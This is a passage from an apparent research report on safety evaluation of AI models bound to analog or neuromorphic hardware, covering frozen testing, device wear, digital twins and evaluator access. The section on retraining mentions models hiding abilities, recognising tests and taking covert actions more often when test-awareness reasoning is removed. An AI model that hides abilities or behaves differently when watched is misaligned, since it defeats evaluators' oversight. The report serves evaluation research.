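Engineers who test learning software often freeze it during the test. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, alternated learning blocks with evaluation blocks. *L2Explorer* (2022), a simulated environment for such tests, lets researchers periodically freeze an agent and measure its abilities separately. Baker and colleagues calculate how learning task B affects task A with a ratio:

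$$BT_{B \to A} = \frac{P_{A,\text{after}}}{P_{A,\text{before}}}$$

Here P is the performance on task A, measured before and after the system learns task B. An evaluator could use this ratio to measure how much an evaluation changed a unit. Suppose the unit scores 60 per cent on ordinary tasks with learning off, goes through a long safety test with learning on, and then scores 57 per cent with learning off again. The ratio is 0.95, so the test reduced the unit's ordinary performance by a twentieth.

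If the switch stops only the changes to weights, a frozen test accurately describes what the unit can do at that moment, but not what it could learn to do by trying and failing. A frozen unit might fail at a cyberattack 20 times in a row but succeed on the tenth attempt with learning on. A safety evaluation of a unit that will learn in service therefore needs a frozen test and a test with learning on. The frozen test should come first because it leaves the unit almost unchanged.

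The switch could also affect more than learning, especially where the same circuit both computes and learns. The evaluator can check by giving the unit the same inputs with learning on and off and comparing its first answers, before learning has had time to make a difference. Living neurons have no such switch. An operator can withhold the feedback that trains them, but they keep changing without any task, as Wagenaar and colleagues found in cultures of rat neurons.

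Baker and colleagues also run each system through several "lifetimes" with the tasks in different orders. Software can start every lifetime from the same saved state, but with device-bound hardware each lifetime uses up a new unit.

### Wear from reading and from writing

Asking a memristor network a question means reading its conductances, which takes a low voltage. Training it means changing them, which takes a higher one. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* derives how much a read disturbs a component compared with a write:

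$$\frac{\text{change per read}}{\text{change per write}} \approx \frac{\sinh(v_r/V_0)}{\sinh(v_w/V_0)}$$

where v_r and v_w are the reading and writing voltages and V₀ is a constant that depends on the material and temperature. The function sinh grows almost exponentially, so a modest difference in voltage has a very large effect. If the reading voltage equals V₀ and the writing voltage is ten times higher, one write changes the component about as much as 9,400 reads.

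This is theory, but Renaudineau and colleagues tested the effect of repeated reading on real devices. They read every memristor in a trained network about 45,000 times over 25 hours, and the network's accuracy stayed within roughly half a percentage point of its starting value. When they wrote the same network's weights onto memristors with a conventional method and repeated the test, accuracy fell by nearly three percentage points, so whether reading is harmless depends on how the weights were set.

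The number of reads is also small for a language model, which uses its weights once for each token it generates. At that rate, 45,000 reads would produce 45,000 tokens. An evaluation with 1,824 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would need about 18 million reads, or 400 times as many. Ordinary customers would soon generate that many tokens too, so a chip that could not tolerate that many reads would have little commercial use.

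Some designs also write data during ordinary queries. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) notes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute intermediate values for every input. If the hardware stores these values in memristors, each query shortens the chip's life. The evaluator needs to know which components a query writes to before assuming that queries cause no wear.

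Writing wears memristors out much faster. *M2RU* (2025), which describes a chip that learns in use, puts their endurance at between a million and a trillion write cycles. It projects 6.9 years of continuous learning for components that last a billion cycles. At a million cycles, the same projection would give two and a half days. Engineers can reduce wear by writing less often. *ERGo* (2026) describes a common technique that reads the stored value first and changes only the bits that differ.

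A small network can be retrained a few times without wearing out the hardware. Renaudineau and colleagues trained a network using at most about 1,000 weak pulses per memristor. In a separate test, four memristors still responded properly after 1.5 million such pulses, enough for more than 1,500 training runs. Four memristors are a small sample, and a large model might need far more pulses. For a few experiments, though, wear is less of a concern than how retraining changes the model.

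### Retraining the only specimen

A model can have abilities it does not show in ordinary tests, perhaps because safety training taught it to refuse or because it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that developers should let outside evaluators fine-tune models and examine versions with fewer safeguards, because safety training can suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it. With a digital model, the evaluator can do both on a spare copy.

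To retrain a device-bound model, the evaluator would have to retrain the original. Removing its refusals could leave the owner with a dangerous machine, and training them back in would produce a third version that nobody had tested. Renaudineau and colleagues repeatedly switched one array between recognising bears and recognising birds. It regained high accuracy each time, but each switch completely erased the previous model. Repeating the original training also does not guarantee the original result. In five runs of the same procedure, their single-layer network reached accuracies between 65.3 and 76.7 per cent.

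A better option might be to record every conductance beforehand and write the values back afterwards. The record corrects for the flaws of one chip, so it is of little use on another, but those flaws are still there when the values are written back to the same chip. The conventionally written network in the reading test gives some idea of how well this could work. The researchers had rounded its weights to six levels, and it scored 90.07 per cent immediately after writing, compared with 90.62 per cent for the unrounded weights in software. It later lost nearly three points, which shows that the restored version was less stable. Similar scores also do not guarantee the same answers.

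Writing conductances more precisely helps only partly, because they change afterwards. Falcone and colleagues needed about 11 pulses per memristor to get within 2 per cent of a target conductance and about 89 to get within 0.2 per cent. Even with the 0.2 per cent limit, the typical error grew at least sixfold in the ten minutes after writing. Restoring a unit also requires access to every component that holds part of what it has learned, which is impossible with living neurons.

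Some tests for hidden behaviour do not change the weights. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited a model's written reasoning to remove passages about whether it was being tested. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. An evaluator could do this with a device-bound language model if the device accepts edited text as input. The evaluator could also train a small digital component that adjusts the device's inputs, though this might miss abilities that would appear only after changes deeper in the network. If a software imitation of the device were accurate enough, the evaluator could retrain that instead.

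### Setting units aside for destructive tests

Crash testers destroy a few cars and apply the results to others of the same model. This works well because the factory reproduces the parts that matter in a crash very closely. A developer could similarly give evaluators some AI units to retrain, damage or dismantle. But the hidden abilities of separately trained units depend more on each unit's own training, so evaluators could infer less about the remaining units.

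Destructive testing uses up a large share of a small fleet. Suppose an evaluator picks five of the 20 units in the Singapore rack at random, a quarter of the total, tests them destructively, and finds no dangerous ability. Even if the test always detects the ability, this result rules out only nine or more bad units with 95 per cent confidence. Eight of the 15 surviving units could still be bad. For a design produced in large numbers, five passes show only that fewer than about 45 per cent of units are bad, at the same confidence level. Destroying more units would strengthen the conclusion but leave fewer units to use.

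A positive result is more useful, because one dangerous unit is enough to show what the design can produce.

Evaluators can also learn more from each sacrificed unit by measuring it thoroughly first. If units that respond unusually to certain harmless questions later turn out to have the hidden ability, evaluators could ask the remaining units the same questions. They would need enough sacrificed units with and without the ability to show that the connection was real. On every unit, it makes sense to start with frozen questioning and leave retraining and physical damage until last, because they spoil the unit for the earlier tests.

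### Measuring the inside of an analog chip

Apollo Research also asks for access to a model's intermediate activations, the internal signals it produces while working out an answer. On a digital computer, these are numbers in memory that software can copy exactly. On an analog chip, they are voltages or currents on tiny wires, and an evaluator cannot access most of them unless the designers provided a connection.

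*IO Pad Integrity in Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Chips* (2026) describes an artificial-neuron chip with test pins for its internal voltage, incoming and outgoing signals, and reset. This is practical for one neuron, but a chip with a million neurons cannot have pins for each one. Designers could route many signals through a few shared pins, one after another. The evaluator would then have to repeat the input for each group of signals, which takes longer and mixes readings from runs with different noise.

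Renaudineau and colleagues used one chip that gave direct access to every memristor but relied on software for multiplication. A smaller array did its own multiplication. An outside evaluator can't choose a chip to suit each experiment, as a research team can, and has to work with whatever access the finished product allows.

Measuring a signal can also change it. Some analog chips, including the Edinburgh ones, hold values as charge on small capacitors. If a probe with capacitance C_p touches a point with capacitance C, the charge spreads over both, and the voltage falls from V to

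$$V' = V\,\frac{C}{C + C_p}$$

if the probe starts uncharged. When the probe's capacitance is a tenth of the circuit's, the voltage drops by about 9 per cent, or 45 millivolts at a point that was at half a volt. Most errors in the Edinburgh neurons occurred at voltage differences below 30 millivolts, so a probe of this size could change the answer that the evaluator was trying to explain.

A small amplifier built into the chip at each test point can pass on a copy of the signal while drawing very little charge. For a device-bound model, the amplifiers should be in place before training starts, so that training adjusts the weights to compensate for any slight disturbance. Adding or removing a probe after training would change the hardware that the weights fit. The amplifiers take up space and power, so designers have to decide early which signals evaluators will need. Some evaluators of digital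 models also suppress an internal signal to see how the behaviour changes. Doing the same on a device would require connections that can drive a signal as well as read it.

Chip engineers have already worked on parts of this problem. *SpikeFI* (2024), a software framework that introduces artificial faults into brain-inspired networks, cites research on compact functional tests for the hardware that runs them, on testing chips while they operate, and on an analog neuron circuit that tests itself. This research mainly concerns faulty components, and a chip without any could still have learned to help with a cyberattack. But compact fault tests would let an evaluator check the hardware before and after a long evaluation without adding many hours. If the chip tests itself, the evaluator also needs an independent way to confirm that the self-test reports faults correctly, such as running it on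 a few deliberately damaged units.

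## Could a digital stand-in be tested instead?

An evaluator could copy, reset and retrain a software imitation of a device as freely as any digital model, but might not know whether the results apply to the device. Some imitations agree closely with small analog devices on the inputs that engineers have tried. No one appears to have shown such agreement for a large model, or for inputs chosen to cause trouble. For now, an imitation is better suited to helping evaluators choose tests for the device than to replacing the device in those tests.

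A digital stand-in could be a digital twin or a distilled copy. A digital twin is a software model of one device's physics, which engineers fit to measurements of that device. A distilled copy is an ordinary neural network that engineers train to reproduce the device's outputs without representing its components.

### Building a digital twin

Engineers usually start with equations for a flawless device. They measure how the real device departs from those equations and add terms for the flaws they find. Where they cannot measure a value directly, they adjust it until the twin's outputs match the device's. If f is the twin and φ stands for its adjustable values, they look for

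$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_i \left\lVert y_i - f(x_i; \varphi) \right\rVert^2$$

where yᵢ is the device's measured output for input xᵢ. They then compare the twin with the device on inputs that they did not use for fitting.

*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues, 2025) models an array of 16 by 16 memory cells in this way. The ideal equations treat each cell's current as independent of its neighbours. On the real chip, switching on neighbouring lines weakened the current, and a large total current lowered the voltage on the shared output wire. Adding both effects to the model cut its typical error from about 3.1 to 1.5 per cent of the output. The researchers' design software had wrongly treated one stray capacitance as negligible, so they had to estimate it with a separate simulation. They also used a single median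 value for the output amplifiers, although the amplifiers differed from column to column.

With an accurate digital twin, an evaluator could run many tests in parallel, read every internal signal and calculate which small changes to an input would change the answer. The evaluator could also retrain the twin to look for hidden abilities without altering the device. This works only if the twin reproduces the device's flaws as well as what the device has learned.

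### Training a distilled copy

To make a distilled copy, engineers can use the method that Hinton suggested for passing learning to a new device, but with an ordinary digital network as the recipient. They run a large set of inputs on the device, record the probability it gives to each answer, and train the network to match. A common measure of the remaining difference on one input is

$$L = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

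where pₖ is the probability that the device gives to answer k, and qₖ is the copy's. The difference is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

This method doesn't require access to the device's internals, but it needs a very large number of outputs, all from one device. At 100 tokens per second, a language model would take 116 days to produce a billion tokens of training material, and a unit that learns in use would change during that time.

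A distilled copy is also a poor subject for some of the most useful tests. Its internal signals may not correspond to the device's, so inspecting them would not reliably show how the device works. Suppose the device can write malicious software but refuses every request for it. The copy would learn to refuse but might never learn to write the software. An evaluator who then trained away the copy's refusals could wrongly conclude that the device lacks the ability too.

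No published work seems to have measured how faithfully a distilled copy can reproduce an analog device, but experiments with digital models give some reason for caution. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that a copy's predictions often remained surprisingly different from the original's, even when the copy had the capacity to match the original perfectly.

### How closely do twins match their devices?

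The closest measured match between a digital twin and its hardware comes from Microsoft's analog optical computer, which computes with light and analog electronics. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a twin that includes up to seven flaws measured on the machine. The researchers trained small networks in the twin, transferred the weights to the hardware, and tested them on standard sets of images of handwritten digits and clothing. The hardware gave the same label as the twin for 99.8 per cent of the images.

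That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of each network was digital. In the smaller version, an ordinary computer used about 12,500 weights to reduce an image's 784 pixels to 16 numbers. The optical machine processed those numbers with 256 weights, and a computer turned the result into a label. About 98 per cent of the weights were therefore identical in the twin and the hardware. A label can also stay the same when the numbers behind it change. In a harder test, where the network had to trace a curve, the researchers averaged 11 runs per point to reduce noise. The hardware still traced the curve poorly near one of its low points, although the twin's curve always stayed within the hardware's normal variation.

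The software model of the Edinburgh chips was less accurate. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* reports that the five chips lost two to nearly six times the 0.39 points of accuracy that the model predicted. The engineers modelled the design without fitting the model to individual chips, so it could not have predicted the differences between them.

Fitting a model to one device can help a great deal, but it takes longer. Xu and colleagues tested one such method, dual-adaptive training, only on a simulated optical device with flaws. The method uses six neural networks that learn to predict the device's errors. It reached 92.3 per cent accuracy in about 1,295 seconds, while a similar method that assumed a flawless device reached only 67.7 per cent in about 395 seconds. The improvement suggests that the fitted model was much closer to the device, but accuracy after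 training does not measure how often the model and the device would give the same answer.

Devices that learn on their own hardware may need far more precise digital twins. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit of 32 components that adjust themselves without a digital processor. An error of one millivolt in a component's control voltage can shift the circuit's output by about a millivolt, and the target outputs for the two classes are only about 2.3 millivolts either side of zero. The researchers estimate that training the circuit through a twin would require a model accurate to about 0.1 per cent. They think this is possible with extensive measurement, but note that many properties of the transistors are hard to control to within even 10 per cent.

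They also warn that small errors in modelling each component can compound across a network, so the gap between the digital model and the hardware tends to widen as the system grows. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for building very large networks permanently into hardware, argues that predictions will never perfectly match the finished device and that large systems will probably need new methods. Neither paper measures the gap for a large AI model, so it is unclear how fast the gap would grow.

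Some claims of near-perfect agreement do not involve a physical device. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) reports that a digital twin matched its hardware to within one part in a million billion, but that hardware was a simulator.

### Why ordinary inputs are not enough

A high overall rate of agreement can hide complete disagreement on rare inputs. Let D be the share of all test inputs on which the twin and the device disagree, and let q be the share that belong to some rare kind, such as attempts to get past a refusal. The rate of disagreement on the rare inputs can be as high as

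$$D_{\text{rare}} \le \min\left(1, \frac{D}{q}\right)$$

Suppose a digital twin agrees with its device on 99.8 per cent of 10,000 inputs, and ten of those inputs are attacks. The twin is wrong about the other 20 inputs, which could include all ten attacks.

Attacks are also more likely than ordinary inputs to expose a twin's errors. A twin mispredicts the device's answer when its error is larger than the device's margin between two answers, and attackers look for inputs where that margin is small. A search for weaknesses in the twin will find some that the device does not have, but trying them on the device would expose these false alarms. Weaknesses that exist only in the device are a more serious problem, because a search of the twin will not find them.

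The inputs used to fit a twin affect where it is accurate. Filippeschi and colleagues fitted one version of their model with random inputs and another with small images of digits, then tested both on new digit images. The typical error was 2.3 per cent for the version fitted with random inputs and 1.5 per cent for the one fitted with images. They recommend fitting with the kind of data the chip will process in use. This suits an engineer who wants good average performance, but a safety evaluator is often interested in inputs that ordinary users rarely send.

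A comparison can also be too easy to reveal a difference. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a twin of a wireless network. The twin's data rate was within 1.45 per cent of the real one for a receiver with a clear line of sight to the transmitter, but 36.5 per cent too low for a receiver without one. The paper cautions that even the close match does not establish that the twin is faithful, because the twin's rate and the real one were both near the 50 megabits per second that the test supplied. Either link might have been able to carry more. Similarly, if a device and its twin both refuse a hundred crude requests for help with a weapon, the evaluator learns little about how they would respond to a skilful one.

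Even a digital stand-in whose internal signals match the device's may give different answers. *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) compares a digital network with an analog circuit built to imitate it. The circuit reproduced the network's internal dynamics in most cases, but when the two used the same output layer, their final answers agreed only to a limited extent. The researchers attribute this to the digital network's reliance on very precise numbers.

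### Checking a stand-in with spot tests

An evaluator could adapt a procedure from engineers who build digital twins of computer networks. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends setting a tolerance for each quantity that matters, then running the same test on the real system and the twin at the same time. The engineers decide beforehand which runs will count as failed, use one recorded script for all measurements, and report whether the twin met each tolerance. Setting the rules in advance stops them from explaining away awkward results.

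For an AI device, the evaluator should report agreement between the device and its twin separately for different kinds of input. One group could be a random sample of ordinary requests, and another could be inputs on which the twin predicts a narrow margin. A third should come from people who attack the device without using the twin, since they may find weaknesses that the twin lacks. If 299 random inputs from one group produced no disagreements, the rule for zero failures would support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the disagreement rate for that group, but not for the others.

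The evaluator also needs to run some inputs on the device several times. If the device changes its answer on 3 per cent of repeated inputs, a twin can't be expected to match every run, and comparing how often each answer occurs would be fairer. The developer should not see the spot tests in advance, because engineers could fit the twin to those inputs and leave it inaccurate elsewhere. If the device drifts or learns, the evaluator should repeat some of the tests at the end, since the twin describes the device as it was when engineers measured it.

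How closely a digital twin must match its device depends on what the twin is for. *Evaluating Calibration-Based Digital Twins for IBM Quantum Hardware Simulation* (2026) calls a twin "near-identical" to a quantum processor at 95 per cent similarity and "usefully similar" at 85 per cent. These thresholds may suit researchers who want to preview a calculation, but in a safety test the remaining 5 per cent could include every dangerous answer.

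### Would a perfect stand-in be a copy of the model?

Arguably, a digital stand-in, or twin, can fully replace a device in testing only if the model was never bound to that device. If a twin matched the device on every input, including attacks, anyone with the twin's file could use it to do whatever the device can do, so the model would be copyable. If nobody can capture the device's behaviour in a file, no twin can match it on every input, and a safety verdict based on a twin could be wrong.

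The best evidence so far that a digital twin can match its hardware comes from a system whose model an evaluator could already examine as a file. Microsoft's twin agrees closely with its hardware, but the researchers trained the model in the twin, so the hardware runs a copy of an existing file. *Beyond Silicon* distinguishes devices trained this way from those that learn through their own physics. Dillavou and colleagues built a circuit of the second kind and trained it without a twin.

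A model could be copyable for testing but still tied to its hardware for everyday use, because a digital twin could be expensive to run. Kalinin and colleagues project that a large version of their machine would do about 100 times as many operations per unit of energy as a leading graphics processor. An evaluator might be able to afford to run a twin of such a machine for a few weeks, while a company serving millions of customers could not. A thief might accept the extra cost, however, so the developer would have to protect the twin as carefully as the weights of a digital model.

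A stand-in could also imitate only part of the device's behaviour. A program that predicts whether the device will refuse a request does not need to be able to carry it out, so it could help test refusals without copying a dangerous ability. This approach would be less useful for testing the ability itself. For example, to predict whether the device can complete a complex cyberattack, a stand-in would probably have to work through most of the attack.

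Even if a digital twin matched the device perfectly, the evaluator would still have to show that it did. Agreement on ordinary inputs would not be enough, and the most direct evidence about attacks would come from trying them on the device. The more a verdict relies on the twin, the more device testing the evaluator needs to justify that reliance.

### Using a rough twin to choose tests

A twin that is too inaccurate for a verdict can still be a good guide to where the device might fail. The Edinburgh model underestimated the chips' losses, but it generally predicted much smaller voltage margins than average for the images on which the chips' output differed from the software's. Those images had no other obvious common feature, apart from a slight excess of arrows pointing down. The model also correctly indicated that the first layer would make more errors than the second. These results exclude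 false alarms, meaning small predicted margins where the chips gave the right output, so it is unclear how much testing the model would have saved.

Researchers already use twins in this way to plan experiments. In *OPERA* (2026), a study of AI agents that run optical experiments, the researchers chose measurement protocols in digital twins, then ran six paired repeats on each of three real instruments without adjusting anything in response to the hardware's results. An evaluator could likewise use a twin to choose a set of attacks, fix the list, and run it on the device. A harmful answer from the device would be valid evidence even if the twin was inaccurate.

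The evaluator should also test some inputs that appear safe on the twin. Suppose there are 100,000 candidate prompts and time to run only 2,000 on the device. The evaluator could run the 1,500 that look most dangerous on the twin, plus 500 drawn at random from the rest. If none of the 500 produces a harmful answer, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of the remaining prompts would, though that could still be nearly 600 prompts. If one of the 500 does produce a harmful answer, the device has a weakness that the twin did not reveal, and engineers can refit the twin before the evaluator ranks the prompts again.

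## Does the evaluator have to go to the device?

Most tests of how a device-bound model behaves could run over a network, because outside evaluators already test copyable models that way. To inspect the hardware or measure its internal signals, an evaluator has to be at the device or have trusted instruments there. But few evaluators can go in person, those who do depend on the host for access, and other researchers may be unable to repeat their work.

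There are four basic arrangements, which an evaluator can combine:

| Arrangement | Tests it allows | Who controls the conditions | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Questions and answers, plus whatever the host's instruments record | The host | The host's software and staff stand between evaluator and device |
| Shipping the device | Almost any, in the evaluator's laboratory | The evaluator | The journey may change the unit |
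| Travelling test kit | A fixed set of tests and measurements | Mostly the host | The host may prepare specially for the test |
| Visit | Almost any that the host permits | Host and evaluator together | The host influences what the evaluator sees |

### Evaluators rarely receive the file

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without receiving its weights. OpenAI provided an API, which let METR send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers. METR could test the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer safeguards, and could read the model's unedited reasoning.

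Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, write that third-party evaluators have typically tested models through an API. Developers sometimes also give evaluators access to unreleased models. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

When a model is a file, outside evaluators get many of the advantages only through the developer, who runs copies in parallel and restores the starting state. An evaluator could send prompts to a device-bound unit through the same kind of interface, but the developer could not copy the unit or restore its starting state.

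Working remotely does not make an evaluator independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

### Testing over a network

Each quantum processor, like each analog AI chip, has its own pattern of errors. IBM put a quantum processor online in 2016, and outside researchers have since tested many such processors remotely. In *Measuring the capabilities of quantum computers* (2022), Timothy Proctor and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested twelve publicly available processors. Their test programs carried out a series of operations and then reversed them, so the researchers knew what answer a flawless processor would give.

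In remote tests of several processors, standard error figures were poor predictors of whether a program would run successfully. The processors also varied widely in how much a program's structure affected their performance. Outsiders can therefore find differences between devices without visiting them, including differences that the usual specifications miss.

Researchers can run physical experiments on living neurons remotely, which goes beyond asking questions and reading answers. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (2024), by Fred Jordan and colleagues, describes a system built by the Swiss company FinalSpark. The system lets researchers elsewhere stimulate brain organoids, which are small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue, record their activity around the clock, and control pumps, cameras and ultraviolet lights. FinalSpark used it with more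 than 1,000 organoids over three years.

In both cases, the host decides which instruments to install and looks after the device between sessions. On a cloud quantum computer, the operator recalibrates the processor, and the operator's software translates each user's program into physical operations. A remote user therefore tests the processor, its calibration and that software together. This may be a fair test of what customers receive, but it can't show which part caused an error. An evaluator of an AI device should ask for a log of temperatures, recalibrations and software changes, although the host would still keep the log.

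A remote evaluator may also be unable to tell how much of the work the device does. In one network tested on Microsoft's analog optical computer, an ordinary computer held about 98 per cent of the weights. An evaluator who saw only the returned labels could not have discovered this. The next section covers the separate problem of proving that the remote device is the one the host claims it is.

Distance rules out some tests that depend on fast feedback. A signal takes more than a tenth of a second to travel from Europe to Australia and back, but cultured neurons respond within milliseconds. To react in time, the evaluator would have to run the test program on a computer beside the device. If that computer belongs to the host, the host could read the test or alter its results.

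Remote access also gives attackers more places to break in. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Shipping the device

When the device is shipped to their own laboratory, evaluators can set the temperature, choose the instruments and take as long as they need. Shipping is also the best arrangement for checking someone else's result, because a second laboratory can test the same unit.

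Hospitals already ship delicate instruments for testing. They measure the output of radiotherapy machines with ionisation chambers, which they send to a specialist laboratory for calibration. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine's TG-51 protocol of 1999 requires the hospital's physicist to make at least two independent checks of the chamber before sending it away and to repeat them when it returns, to make sure its properties did not change in transit.

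An evaluator could check an AI unit in the same way, with learning switched off. On one Edinburgh chip, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation below 0.14 percentage points. If an evaluator ran the full test once before shipping and once after, noise alone would rarely produce a difference larger than

$$1.96 \times 0.14 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.39 \text{ points}$$

A larger difference would suggest that the journey had changed the chip. With ten runs before and ten after, the threshold falls to about 0.12 points. The evaluator should compare individual answers as well as scores.

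The risk of moving a device depends on its hardware. A memristor should keep its learned conductance without power, but charge stored on a small capacitor leaks away. Optical parts can move out of alignment, and misalignment sharply reduced accuracy in one of Xu and colleagues' experiments. Living cultures need warmth and nutrients throughout the trip. FinalSpark automated its fluid supply partly because reaching into the incubator disturbed the organoids, so a journey by road or air could disturb them much more.

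If a unit changes in transit, testing it on arrival will not show how it behaved before it left. The return trip could change it again, so the owner would need to recheck it before putting it back into service. The evaluator might also decide to test the unit where it will be used, because a result from ideal laboratory conditions may not hold in a warm data centre.

Shipping the device also requires more trust from the developer than offering an API, because the developer hands over the model itself instead of keeping the weights. Someone who stole the package could use the only working unit, though they could not copy the model as a file.

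### Sending a test kit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization have tested radiotherapy machines by post since 1969. The IAEA mails a hospital small capsules of a powder that stores energy when radiation hits it. Hospital staff put the capsules in water, deliver what they believe is a specified dose, and mail them back. The IAEA then heats the powder, which gives off light in proportion to the dose it received, and compares that dose with the one the hospital reported.

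In *The IAEA/WHO TLD postal dose quality audits for radiotherapy* (2003), Joanna Izewska and colleagues reviewed 1,317 such audits from 1998 to 2001. Participants passed if the dose they stated and the dose the IAEA measured agreed to within 5 per cent, and 84 per cent did. The IAEA had also asked hospitals how they worked out the dose, and the quarter that sent no details did worse than average.

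More elaborate kits test a whole treatment. *Credentialing results from IMRT irradiations of an anthropomorphic head and neck phantom* (Andrea Molineu and colleagues, 2013) describes a plastic head and neck with radiation detectors inside. Each institution scanned this dummy, planned a treatment for it and irradiated it as if it were a patient. Between 2001 and 2011, 763 institutions did this a total of 1,139 times. About 82 per cent of the attempts were within the limits of 7 per cent error in dose and 4 millimetres in position.

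Institutions also run their own checks before treating a patient. *Institutional patient-specific IMRT QA does not predict unacceptable plan delivery* (2014), by Stephen Kry and colleagues, compared these checks with the independent test for 855 irradiations of the dummy. The institutions' checks had flagged only 2 to 18 per cent of those that failed the independent test, depending on how the researchers interpreted the checks' results. This is strong evidence for using an outside instrument, even when the host is competent and honest.

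A kit for AI devices could be a sealed computer that connects to a unit's inputs and outputs, sends it questions the host has not seen, and records the answers. It could carry its own thermometer and voltage meter. A small reference chip with known behaviour would show whether the kit had changed on the way.

Using the same kit everywhere makes comparisons between units easier. The earlier two-level model of a unit's score gains a term h for the effect of the site and a term k for the kit's error:

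$$y_i = \mu + u_i + h_i + k + e_i$$

If k stays constant, it cancels when the evaluator compares two units:

$$y_1 - y_2 = (u_1 - u_2) + (h_1 - h_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

When units are tested at different sites, local conditions can affect the comparison, so a weak unit can look the same as a sound unit in a hot room. Units in one place, such as the 20 living-neuron computers in the Singapore rack, are easier to compare because they share most of their surroundings. For units at different sites, the evaluator could record the conditions or, if the hardware can be moved safely, swap two units and test them again.

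Radiotherapy audits have an advantage over AI tests because they measure a physical dose whose correct value is known in advance. An AI test kit would carry a finite set of questions, and a host that recorded them could prepare its next unit for the same test. A unit that learns in use might also retain them. The kit would therefore need new questions of similar difficulty for each site. Staff would also know they were being tested and could recalibrate the device or cool the room more carefully than usual.

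### Visiting the device

Some machines are hard to move and too complicated for a kit. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, aims to determine whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 that does work worth more than it costs. DARPA describes three stages. Companies first explain their concept for a complete machine, then submit a detailed plan for developing it. An independent team does not test whether the hardware works as intended until the third stage.

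The initiative judges whether a design is likely to succeed and does not certify individual machines. But its practice of studying the design before examining the hardware would suit AI devices, because evaluators would arrive knowing which measurements to make. Many quantum processors operate in refrigerators at close to absolute zero, so it is often easier to take the experts to the machine than to move the machine.

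An evaluator on site can trace cables, look for an undeclared computer or network connection, and watch staff calibrate the device. They can also follow up a surprising result with a new test the same afternoon. Charnock and Williams's team gives similar reasons for having evaluators work inside AI companies, and notes that nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing already use on-site inspection.

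An evaluator who visits the device still cannot see inside a sealed chip and depends on the test points that the designers built in. If the test points are suitable, the host could send the readings over a network. The evaluator would then need to visit mainly to check that the instruments were connected correctly and that nobody could alter the data.

Visits are also slow when units are scattered. Ruling out a 5 per cent rate of bad units requires a sample of 59, and a team that spent three weeks with each would need 177 weeks, or about three years and five months. Kits or network access would allow the tests to run at the same time.

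### How much access is enough?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to fill the gap:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
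- **AL2** adds substantial information and grey-box access, which means a limited view of the internals, such as some internal signals or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. It might suit a significant jump in capabilities.
- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can inspect the internals fully and retrain the model, which might be warranted when a decision to release it depends on the results.

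Researchers proposed the levels, which have no official status. The researchers think the levels match three standards that the Code mentions: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They also treat time as part of access. Outside evaluators have had anything from no time before a model's release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

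Developers of digital models can give some white-box access remotely, through software that lets an evaluator examine internal signals without releasing the weights. AL1 and the output probabilities in AL2 would be just as easy to provide remotely from a device-bound unit. Access to other internal signals would depend on what the manufacturer built into the chip. Retraining, part of AL3, would alter the only specimen, so an owner might reasonably refuse it even to a fully trusted evaluator. An agreement would also need to specify physical access, including which instruments an evaluator may attach and whether anyone may open the case.

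Developers have security reasons to limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify seven types of risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They rate the severity of these risks for each of six kinds of access and match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual protections. Their work had Google's support and drew on 39 experts.

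Hurel and colleagues wrote about closed digital models, but the balance of risks would differ for a device. Nobody could steal a device-bound model by downloading a file, although someone with enough of its outputs could try to train an imitation. Manipulation would be more serious, because the developer may be unable to restore an altered unit. Remote questioning with learning switched off would limit that risk, while letting an evaluator change conductances, whether on site or remotely, would increase it.

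### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, AI companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators study company practices and internal systems rather than unusual hardware, but their experience shows what on-site work is like in the AI industry.

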